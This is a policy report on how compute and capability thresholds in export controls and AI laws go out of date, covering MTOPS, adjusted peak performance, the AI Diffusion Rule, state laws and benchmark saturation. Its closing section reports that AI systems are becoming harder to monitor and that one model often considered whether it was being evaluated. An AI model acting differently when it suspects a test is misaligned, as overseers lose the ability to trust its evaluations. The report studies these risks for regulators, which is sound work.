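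Congress responded with the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which became law in November 1997. Exporters had to tell Commerce before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the sale needed a licence if Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within 10 days. Commerce also had to check on each such machine after delivery.

The Act let the President raise these levels, but only after sending Congress a report that covered three things:

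- how far other countries could already supply computers between the old level and the new one
- all the potential military uses of computers at the new level
- how those uses would affect US national security

A new notification level could take effect only 180 days after Congress received the report. At the average rate of growth, desktops became about a third faster in that time. In August 2000 President Clinton raised the licensing and notification levels to 28,000 MTOPS. The licensing level changed immediately, but the notification level did not change until 26 February 2001, after Clinton had already announced a licensing level of 85,000.

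In October 2000, Congress shortened the required wait between the President's report on a change and the change taking effect. The wait was 60 days when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced MTOPS, and desktop performance rose only about a tenth in that time. The last two changes took effect soon after the minimum wait. The 190,000 MTOPS limit took effect 67 days after the President's report of 28 December 2001, and the 2006 change took effect 80 days after its report.

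The Act's own numbers also went out of date. Commerce had to inspect every machine above 2,000 MTOPS until Congress tied the inspections to the notification level in October 1999. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 inspections in China were still outstanding, some for computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled.

### The dispute over the justifications

GAO reviewed the President's reports and repeatedly found that they said a lot about what was on the market and little about security.

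GAO had already made a similar complaint about the 1996 increase. Commerce and Defense had relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. GAO found no empirical evidence in the study for these conclusions. The departments had also asked for an assessment of what countries such as China could do with the machines, but the study did not include one because the government did not systematically collect the information. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS if machines twice as fast were beyond control.

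GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reviewed the August 2000 increase in the limit. It compared the President's report with a list of military applications from a study that the Defense and Commerce departments had paid for in 1998. The list had 172 applications that ran on computers up to the new limit, and the President's report mentioned 22. Defense officials said they lacked the resources for an independent review and had taken three of the study's ten categories.

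The highest limit, 190,000 MTOPS, had the weakest justification. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, asked for an increase in August 2001, and the President's report that December predicted that ten named companies would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002. GAO checked with the companies in May 2002, and its report *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one, Unisys, was making them and that some of the others had no plans to. Commerce had not done its own study of foreign supply, and told GAO that industry had made its case informally. Machines at or below the limit could do 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing, so the limit called for some analysis of what they could do for other militaries.

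Industry argued that foreign rivals would take any sales US companies lost, and that export revenue paid for the research that kept the United States ahead. The figures for the fastest machines offer little evidence for the first claim. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, and Japan sold no such computers to China, Russia or India. The small number of refusals also means the limit was stopping very little.

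The executive branch's better reply was that buyers could link ordinary computers together. Commerce answered the 2002 review by quoting GAO's own 2000 finding that such linking had made the controls ineffective. The State Department accepted several of GAO's criticisms of the report but said they did not change the conclusion that fast computers could "no longer be controlled effectively". GAO replied that linked machines were slower and harder to run, and cited an October 2001 Defense Department analysis that reached the same conclusion. Defense officials were divided on this.

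Later evidence favours Commerce and State on the main point. By November 2005, linked machines made up 360 of the world's 500 fastest listed computers. But Congress had asked for an assessment of military uses and never got one. The Defense Department said in 2006, plausibly, that analysing every application was impractical because there were too many and they changed too fast. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) noted that the President's report did not mention this difficulty, and that the departments had not asked Congress to change the requirement. Defense officials thought an assessment of selected uses would be more helpful, but they did not provide one.

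### Why MTOPS failed

Raising the number could not fix two of the faults in MTOPS.

One problem was that the limit applied to individual machines. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work together on one problem over a fast network, and nobody needed a licence to buy the parts. In May 1999 a Commerce advisory committee reported that people had used readily available components to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the limit for a civilian buyer in China at the time. Universities in South Carolina and research centres in India were running such systems.

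A cluster could only partly replace a supercomputer. In 2000, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost. Clusters also needed more staff to run, though Livermore expected this to matter less in China and India, where skilled labour was cheap. Some problems still required a single fast machine, either because they could not be split into parts or because they needed an answer within moments on a battlefield.

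The other fault was that the MTOPS formula counted operations on short numbers. Chip makers had added circuits to cheap processors that performed many of these operations at once, mainly for sound and pictures. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, counting them overstated the chips' ability at scientific work by as much as a factor of two. The work that worried officials, such as simulating weapons, needed long, precise numbers. A machine full of cheap processors could therefore get the same rating as a vector supercomputer, a specialised and expensive design that applies one instruction to a long list of numbers, even though the supercomputer was much better at such simulations.

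At a meeting in December 1997, officials, companies and academics found that computers' real performance already differed from their MTOPS ratings by up to a factor of two. They judged MTOPS still good enough for single processors, but recommended that the government re-evaluate any such measure every two years. By 2000, GAO found that government and industry experts agreed MTOPS was no longer valid.

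### Six years to find a replacement

Recognition time was almost six years, counted from the May 1999 report on clusters to April 2005, when the United States proposed a new measure to its Wassenaar partners. They agreed to it in December, and the US rule took effect on 24 April 2006, so procedure time was about a year.

Part of the delay was technical. Commerce's advisers considered counting processors, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. They also considered a standard speed test, but its result changed with the operating system, and companies warned that designers would build machines to get around any test. Measuring power use worked even worse, because two computers with the same speed could give different readings if one was in a bigger box.

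The law was another obstacle. The 1998 Act set its limits in MTOPS, and Commerce said in 2002 that replacing the measure would require a change in the statute. The United States gave this as one reason for rejecting a European proposal to drop the MTOPS limit from the Wassenaar list. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the Act's computer provisions. But the 2006 rule cited no amendment. The President sent Congress the usual report, with the new limit in the new unit.

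Views of the replacement also changed. In 2002 the State Department said that a measure based on adjusted floating-point speed was unacceptable to other Wassenaar members and would favour some manufacturers over others. In 2005 the members adopted such a measure, after the Defense and Energy departments had tested machines against the work they actually did, a group of officials and companies had developed the formula, and Japan had tried it out with its own industry.

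### How adjusted peak performance works

The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = weight × peak 64-bit operations per second, in trillions

The measure multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, and adds the results to give a total for the machine in weighted teraflops (WT). The weights roughly reflect how much of its peak speed each type of machine achieves on real problems. With the limit at 0.75 WT, a vector supercomputer needed a licence above 0.83 trillion operations a second, and any other machine above 2.5 trillion.

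Leaving short numbers out of the measure corrected the inflated ratings of cheap chips but did nothing about clusters, which officials no longer tried to stop. They set the limit high enough to allow for the clusters China had already built, and kept controls only on the most advanced specialised machines.

The change of unit also raised the limit substantially. Every computer below the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS was also below the new limit of 0.75 WT, and so were many computers above the old one. BIS acknowledged this and expected about 90% fewer licence applications in the next six months. GAO found that 28 of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed for tier 3 countries since the 2002 increase would no longer need a licence. It also could not work out from the government's papers why officials had chosen 0.75 over the other levels they considered. Checking a proposed rule against past licences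 takes little work, and is especially useful when the old and new limits are in different units.

### Why APP understates AI chips

The reasoning of 2006 works against APP when the worry is AI, because AI training relies on the short numbers that APP ignores.

Nvidia's A100, for example, does just under 10 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so its APP is about 2.9 WT with the ordinary weight, or nearly 9 WT with the weight for vector processors. Its total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992 is based on its 16-bit speed, which does not count toward APP. If calculated from its 64-bit speed, the TPP would be 624.

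A chip without 64-bit circuits would have an APP of zero, however fast it trained models. APP was a reasonable choice for a limit aimed at weapons simulation, but members would have to add a second measure to the Wassenaar list to cover AI.

### The limits that officials forgot

Export regulations repeat their limits in many places, so the 2006 rule had to do more than change the main number. It converted or removed MTOPS figures in about 20 provisions. While preparing the rule, officials found one that nobody had updated for years.

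US law required the government to notify Congress 30 days before licensing certain goods for military, police or intelligence users in countries on its terrorism list. A 1996 rule exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less. At that time national security controls began at 260 MTOPS, so the exemption covered machines between 260 and 500. In 1998 the threshold for those controls rose to 2,000, so the exemption no longer covered anything. BIS acknowledged that it had "repeatedly overlooked" the 500 MTOPS figure as the main limit went up, and deleted it.

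This mistake did little harm, because an exemption that covers nothing does not loosen a rule. An outdated figure in a restriction would have been worse, because it would have kept restricting ordinary office computers.

The conversion from MTOPS to APP also changed the order of some limits. For limits that had no Wassenaar equivalent, officials found a chip whose MTOPS rating matched the old limit, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. But chips with the same MTOPS rating can do different amounts of 64-bit work, so a higher limit in MTOPS could become a lower one in APP. A limit of 12,000 MTOPS for certain exports to Libya became 0.003 WT, while a limit of 28,000 MTOPS for foreign-made computers with US chips going to countries such as Iran became 0.002 WT.

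In 2006, BIS removed MTOPS from the entries for computers but kept it in several entries for microprocessors. It moved the formula to the microprocessor part of the list so that exporters could still calculate MTOPS.

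## Rules that adjust themselves or must be reviewed by a date

The forgotten 500 MTOPS exemption stayed in US regulations for years because nobody was responsible for checking it. Lawmakers can guard against this by writing revision into the rule itself, in any of five ways.

| Device | Who acts | If nobody acts | How companies could game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | Whoever publishes the figures that go into it | The threshold keeps moving, or sticks if the figures stop | Exaggerate or hide the figures |
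| Comparison with open models | Developers who publish models, and whoever judges how good they are | The threshold stays at its starting number | Publish one model to free others from the rule |
| Review date | A named agency | The old threshold stays, but the agency has missed a deadline | Time releases and disclosures around the review |
| Expiry date | Whoever has to renew the rule | The rule ends | Delay the renewal |
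| Standing delegation | An agency or expert body, whenever it chooses | The old threshold stays, and nobody has missed a deadline | Choose what the experts see, and when |

A formula works best when a neutral body publishes the figures it uses. For example, US companies must notify the government of large mergers, and the size threshold changes each year with gross national product, which government statisticians calculate. For AI, the obvious figure to use is the size of the largest training run, but often only the developer knows it. Suppose a law set its threshold at a tenth of the largest known run. A company that announced a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would raise the threshold to 2 × 10^26 and exempt its own smaller models. A company that kept the run secret would keep the threshold lower, which might benefit it if smaller rivals then remained subject to the rule.

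Lawmakers could avoid this by raising the threshold at a fixed yearly rate, but then they would have to guess the rate. If they raised it fivefold a year and training runs grew only 2.5-fold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

Delay helps a rule's supporters if the rule stays in force after a missed review date, but helps its opponents if the rule expires unless renewed. EU lawmakers put the burden on opponents when they gave the Commission the power to change the compute threshold, because that power lapses after five years only if Parliament or the Council objects to renewing it.

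Drafters can also let a number expire inside a rule that continues. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790 million TPP of advanced chips for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. BIS set no figure for later years. It promised to review the allocations annually with the State, Energy and Defense departments, and wrote that its licensing policies would continue unless it changed the regulations. If they had not agreed on a new figure by 2028, the policy of approving sales up to an allocation would have remained in force with no allocation set. A rule that contains an expiring number should state what applies after that number expires.

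### Three schedules for the EU threshold

Erben and colleagues compare three ways of keeping the EU threshold current in *Training Compute Thresholds*, their study for the Joint Research Centre.

Dynamic thresholds would follow the largest known training runs, for example by staying at one-tenth of their size. They would adjust automatically, but developers would struggle to plan because another company's announcement could change whether the rule covers their model. Leading companies might also disclose information strategically. The researchers' most serious objection is that the formula ignores better algorithms, so the threshold would keep rising while smaller models caught up.

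Under regular reviews, the regulator would reconsider the threshold every year or every six months, after consulting industry and technical experts. This gives it time to consider its own staffing and the evidence on risk. But developers know the dates, so they can schedule training runs and disclosures around them, and if a breakthrough came just after a review, the regulator would have to wait until the next one to account for it.

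Under ongoing assessment, a scientific panel or dedicated office would follow developments continuously and adjust the threshold when it judged a change necessary. It would need many skilled staff and procedures that kept its decisions open to scrutiny. Companies could face new duties with little warning. They could also try to influence when the threshold changed by disclosing a capability they had no plans to release.

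Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer ongoing assessment. They think a body that watches continuously will notice trends that an occasional review would miss, and its staff will build expertise that a committee meeting once or twice a year could not. A permanent body would also give foreign regulators someone to work with, making it harder for companies to seek out the country with the weakest rules. The researchers expect these benefits to outweigh the uncertainty for companies, but would reconsider if the relationship between training compute and capability changed fundamentally.

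They also suggest combining the schedules with an emergency procedure to handle sudden breakthroughs and a minimum period between changes to give developers some stability.

Ongoing assessment would help the EU recognize sooner that a rule needs revising, but it would not shorten the revision procedure, because the Commission would still have to adopt a delegated act. The EU already has much of this arrangement in the AI Office and its scientific panel, yet the Commission has not proposed a new threshold 16 months after the old one was reported to be outdated. The researchers base their case on what a standing body could do, but the EU's record suggests that such a body may put off the decision.

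A review date would help with this. The Commission could monitor frontier AI continuously and be required to publish a reasoned decision every six or twelve months, even if it decided to change nothing. Erben and colleagues come close to this combination, since their method for calculating a threshold assumes a review period.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's moving line for model weights

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS tried comparing closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, with open ones. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By default, BIS would refuse licences for buyers headquartered outside the United States and 18 allies. It chose 10^26 because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Government experts also expected the next generation of models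 to make dangerous activities much easier.

BIS exempted all open models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that "for now" the benefits of publishing weights, such as letting small research groups study a model's safety, outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because a hostile government would have no reason to steal a model when it could download a better one.

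The control's threshold therefore started at 10^26 and could only loosen. The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *The Parting Blow* that the exemption let the threshold "float upwards" as developers published stronger models.

An exporter could decide for itself whether its model was exempt, using guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. According to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, it could also ask BIS to confirm its answer. The limit of the exemption could therefore move without any official decision. But an exporter that judged wrongly would have broken the law, so cautious companies would probably have waited for the government's opinion.

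#### Two invented models

Suppose an American company has a closed model called Heron, which was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and averages 70 on widely used benchmarks. Another company publishes an open model called Wren, which was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and at first averages 60. Because Heron was trained with more than 10^26 operations and is better than any open model, the first company needs a licence to export Heron's weights.

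A year later, a new version of Wren scores 75 and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Heron is now weaker than a model that anyone can download, so the company can export it without this licence, even though BIS has not amended the rule.

The outcome is less clear if Wren improves in a different way, because BIS described the exemption in two ways. In its explanation of the rule, BIS exempted closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. In the legal note, it exempted models trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one. The table applies both tests to Heron, assuming that matching Wren would take as many operations as Wren's developer used.

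| What happens | Heron's score | Wren's score | Operations used for Wren | Heron under the "less powerful" test | Heron under the legal note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wren starts behind | 70 | 60 | 5 × 10^25 | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Wren overtakes with more compute | 70 | 75 | 3 × 10^26 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Wren overtakes with better methods | 70 | 75 | 8 × 10^25 | Exempt | Needs a licence |
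| Heron has better methods and stays ahead | 85 | 75 | 3 × 10^26 | Needs a licence | Exempt |

In the third row, the company needs a licence to export a model worse than one that is free. In the last row, it can export a model better than any free one without a licence, because Wren's developer used more compute to get a worse result. The legal note works as intended only if developers of open and closed models use compute about equally well, but BIS thought closed developers got more from the same compute.

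#### Realistic or self-defeating?

BIS realistically expected foreign companies to keep releasing stronger models, and concluded that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective. A fixed threshold of 10^26 training operations would eventually have stopped American companies from exporting models that customers could replace with free downloads.

Critics could answer that the control would have disappeared just as the danger spread. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the rule "largely symbolic". The pace of loosening would also have depended on who published the best open model, which could have been a Chinese company such as DeepSeek, although China was the rule's main target.

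Companies could have sped up the loosening too. A developer with several closed models could have published one to free the weaker ones from the licence requirement, or tuned an open model to score well on the benchmarks. The rule also did not cover closed models made by further training a published one, provided that the extra training took no more than 25% of the original operations or 2 × 10^25, whichever was higher. A company could have published a base model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, then used up to 7.5 × 10^25 more to train a private version that it could export without this licence.

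The comparison suits an export control, which is meant to keep something from people who cannot get it elsewhere. It would be a poor basis for a safety law, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon needs safeguards even if many other models can do the same.

Even for export control, an average of benchmarks was probably the wrong measure. Heron could score lower than Wren overall and still be much better at breaking into computer networks, and a foreign intelligence service would want it for that. Comparing the models on dangerous abilities would have fixed this, but the government would have had to test both.

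Two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would repeal the rule, so nobody found out how the threshold would have moved in practice.

### The update clauses in California and New York

California and New York both set their thresholds for frontier models at 10^26 operations, and both require an agency to report regularly on whether the law needs updating. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

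| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Extra duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue of $500 million or more |
| Who recommends updates | Department of Technology | Department of Financial Services |
| First report due | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | From 1 January 2028, then yearly |
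| First report so far | None listed in August 2026 | None; the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Who can change the number | The Legislature | The legislature |

#### California

Under the review clause described on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend whether and how to update three definitions, so that "frontier model" still covers models at the frontier and the two definitions of developers still cover the right companies. The clause settles whether the threshold should follow the frontier, which is still an open question in the EU. If the largest models move far beyond 10^26 operations, the clause points towards a higher threshold. It does not require the department to look for dangerous smaller models. According to SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such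 models may pose catastrophic risks one day, and lawmakers may then need to pass another law.

The department must also consider whether:

- developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
- they can work this out simply
- outsiders can check the answer

These criteria favour a fixed number over a formula tied to the largest run, because a developer cannot know in advance how large a competitor's run will be. They also disfavour capability tests, because nobody can test a model before training it. The department must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with any federal definition that is consistent with the Act's purposes.

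The public could comment until the end of May 2026. The department asked people not to include confidential information, so it cannot use this consultation to learn training compute figures that companies keep secret. It also does not receive companies' reports of safety incidents, which go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The department could still ask companies or that centre for help, but the clause gives it no power to demand figures.

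In August 2026, the state's list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed. The deadline is 1 January 2027. The list has a row for each report due up to 2039.

The department can only recommend changes, so BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, another law firm's note, is too generous in claiming that the yearly assessment keeps the regulation current. If the department is late, or the Legislature ignores its advice, the threshold stays at 10^26. If the department recommends a change on the last permitted day and the Legislature passes a bill during 2027, the new definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the recommendation.

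California's lawmakers had considered stronger clauses than those in SB 53 as enacted. SB 1047, an earlier bill, would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year from 2027 updating the definition of a covered model, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a legislation-tracking site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly (2025) analysis, he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but lawmakers replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

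Elected lawmakers should arguably make this decision themselves, because the definition determines which companies face penalties and a legislature is more accountable for that choice than an attorney general. But lawmakers could have let an agency change the number and kept a veto, as the EU's Parliament and Council do over delegated acts.

#### New York

New York's Department of Financial Services must send its report to the governor and legislative leaders. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the report will include anonymised information about safety incidents, other facts relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any recommended updates to the law. Unlike California's clause, New York's does not require a judgement on each definition, so a report that recommends no updates might not mention the threshold.

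New York's department should have better evidence, though. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a new office inside it, usually within 72 hours. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. By January 2028 the office should have a year of these reports. If several incidents involved models just above the 10^26 threshold, for example, it would have a reason to advise against raising it.

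The department can also write regulations, which California's cannot. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a section on rulemaking authority, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the department may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". It could probably use this power to explain how developers should count operations, which can decide whether a model near the threshold is covered. But the figure of 10^26 is in the Act's definitions, so replacing it would mean changing the law, which only the legislature can do.

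Either state's threshold could also stop applying before a review changes it. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers both laws prime targets.

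## Writing and updating rules based on capability tests

California and New York wrote 10^26 operations into their definitions, so only a new law can bring in a smaller model, whatever that model can do. A capability-based rule avoids this problem but takes more drafting. It needs:

- a named harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon
- a test of whether a model could help to cause it
- a pass mark, meaning the result at which the rule starts to apply (so a developer may hope to fall short of it)
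- a tester
- a date for testing
- a consequence

A rule based on a capability test is easier to avoid if it leaves out the test date or the pass mark. Without a date, a company can test an early version and release a stronger one. Without a pass mark, two testers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

### What existing rules specify

| Part | AI Act, Article 51 | EU Code of Practice | Company frameworks | US pre-release framework |
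| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | None named | Four, including cyberattacks and weapons | Chosen by the company | Cyberattacks |
| Test | "Appropriate" tools and benchmarks | Chosen by the company | Chosen by the company | Classified benchmarks |
| Pass mark | Matching the most advanced models | Tiers the company defines | Thresholds the company defines | Classified |
| Tester | None named | Company, normally with outside evaluators | Company, sometimes with outside testers | National Security Agency (NSA) director decides |
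| Date | None | Before release and afterwards | Before release and after a set amount of progress | Before release |
| Consequence | Systemic-risk duties | Stronger safeguards or no release | Stronger safeguards | Voluntary early access for the government |

Under the AI Act, a model has "high impact capabilities" if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises whenever someone releases a more capable model, so an existing model could stop meeting the definition while remaining as dangerous as before.

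To designate a smaller model, the Commission applies the criteria in *Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that a widely used model with a political or cultural bias can distort public debate even if it is far from the frontier. Capability tests would not detect this danger. They think it is less severe than help with weapons, but almost certainly happening already.

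The Code of Practice does name harms. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the four that providers must always assess:

- large-scale cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of human control over a model

Each company then defines its own risk tiers for these harms, so two companies can put the same ability in different tiers. Vanschoren also finds that cybersecurity tests are fairly mature, while tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Rule drafters could therefore set a precise pass mark for hacking today but not for manipulation.

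### What triggers the US pre-release framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A&O Shearman, a law firm, traces the order to Anthropic's release of its first Mythos model in April and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber. The agencies had 60 days to develop the process and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The NSA director consults other officials and then decides whether a model has reached that level, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

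The framework therefore depends on a test result and an official's decision. Developers can ask during development whether a model will qualify. According to Pillsbury, they may give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", so the period can end well before a public release. The order does not require this, but Commerce's action against Anthropic ten days after the order showed that the government had other ways to stop a release.

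Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not say who had seen it or when companies would use it. In October, outsiders still did not know which models it covers, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Officials were making decisions before the framework was finished. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that the government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release on 26 June, 36 days before the framework was due.

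Keeping a test of hacking ability secret prevents developers from training on the questions and attackers from learning from them. It also lets the agencies replace an outdated test without a public procedure. But outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies have done so, or whether they have changed the pass mark for a well-connected company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence. The government could meet much of this objection by keeping only the questions secret and publishing what harm the test covers, who runs it and a description of the pass mark.

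### Why a named danger should age well

Suppose a rule covers any model that enables someone with an undergraduate biology degree to make a known pathogen. If the first such model takes 10^26 FLOP to train and another developer later trains one with 10^24, the rule covers both. A compute threshold set at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall a hundredfold to cover the second model, and it would then also cover many harmless models.

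Dangerous abilities spread quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A rule revision that takes a year would come after anyone could download these models, but a rule that names the ability would cover them from the start.

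This advantage depends on the wording of the threshold. Many definitions compare the help a model gives an attacker with the help available from existing tools. If those tools include other AI models, the release of one dangerous open model can exempt every later model, because none of them adds much to what anyone can download. BIS deliberately included a similar exemption in its AI Diffusion Rule, which made sense for an export control. A safety rule needs a fixed comparison. OpenAI used one in April 2025, when it defined its threshold for biological and chemical weapons relative to the tools available in 2021.

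### How fast tests wear out

A fixed definition still needs a working test, and many AI benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two, because every leading model scores close to the maximum. A companion to Vanschoren's study, in the same Joint Research Centre collection, shows the difficulty. Its researchers wanted a practical test for "high impact capabilities" and combined four existing benchmarks into one score:

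score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each benchmark score is the fraction of answers a model gets right. MMLU-Pro covers general knowledge, the hardest version of GPQA ("diamond") covers graduate-level science, the hardest level of MATH covers contest problems, and HumanEval covers short programming tasks. The researchers tested 33 models and weighted the scores using a statistical method that finds the combination on which models differ most. As an illustration, they set the threshold at 0.99, the combined score of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

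A model that answered everything correctly would score 4.90. OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 3.11 in early 2025, more than halfway from the pass mark to the maximum. A regulator could therefore raise the pass mark only a little further before it needed harder benchmarks. The researchers chose GPT-4o as an example for February 2025, but by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic.

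| Benchmark | Best score in early 2025 | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 97% | The researchers thought it might be exhausted by May 2025 |
| MATH, hardest level | 95% | Little room left |
| GPQA, hardest version | 72% | Google reported 92% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 62% | Anthropic reported 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025; OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 |

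The scores in the first three rows come from the study's 33 models. The 62% is Anthropic's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple setup. OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, abandoned the benchmark because many of the remaining problems had faulty checks and models had seen some of the answers in training. Joint Research Centre researchers had recommended it for regulators only months before.

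Tests of dangerous abilities are also becoming too easy. AISI measures hacking skill on two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into. In May 2026, a month after Mythos first launched, a newer version became the first model to complete the range called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It completed the other range in 6 of 10. AISI can still measure progress by counting successful attempts, but it will need a harder range once models succeed every time.

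The companion study recommends reviewing the benchmarks, the pass mark and the instructions for running the tests every six months, and Vanschoren would probably apply the same schedule to safety benchmarks. The most frequent reviews that Erben and colleagues propose for compute thresholds are also every six months. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, are a little more optimistic. They designed a test for whether a model counts as general-purpose and want the approach to remain relevant for about two years, although they expect its thresholds to need continuing revision. They rate each question by how demanding it is, so a regulator could add harder questions and keep the same scale.

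Testers can also measure the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The measure has no top score, so a pass mark of, say, 40 hours would stay meaningful after easy tasks became trivial. But to keep up, testers would have to build tasks twice as long every seven months and check that skilled people do need that long to finish them.

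EU law is poorly suited to replacing benchmarks often. If the Commission wrote specific benchmarks into a delegated act, each change would take at least 201 days on the fast schedule, longer than the six-month cycle the researchers recommend. Lawmakers would do better to put the harm and a description of the pass mark in the binding text and leave the choice of benchmarks to guidelines. The Commission changed its guidelines within three months in 2025. Companies would lose some legal certainty, because guidelines do not bind the courts.

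### Better prompting and better tools

The same model can get very different results depending on how a tester runs it. In the companion study, DeepSeek's R1 ranked third from bottom of the 33 models because it kept reaching the length limit before giving an answer. It placed below Meta's Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, although it was about as capable as OpenAI's o1. The researchers noticed the fault and called the run a proof of concept, but a regulator might have missed a less obvious fault and exempted one of the strongest open models of the time.

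A model's test results can also improve after release without new training. Anthropic raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 62% to 70% by letting it attempt each problem several times and discarding the weaker solutions. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most such improvements raise performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that some raise it more than a twentyfold increase would. A result from release day may therefore understate what users can do with the model a year later.

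A regulator can allow for this by setting the pass mark below the level it considers dangerous and requiring another test after a fixed period or when better tools appear. To guard against companies that test half-heartedly, the companion study proposes that if the regulator gets a much better result with the methods a company claims to have used, the regulator's result should count.

### When models recognise a test

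Testers also have to worry about models that notice they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. This was one test of one model, and considering the possibility doesn't mean the model acted on it.

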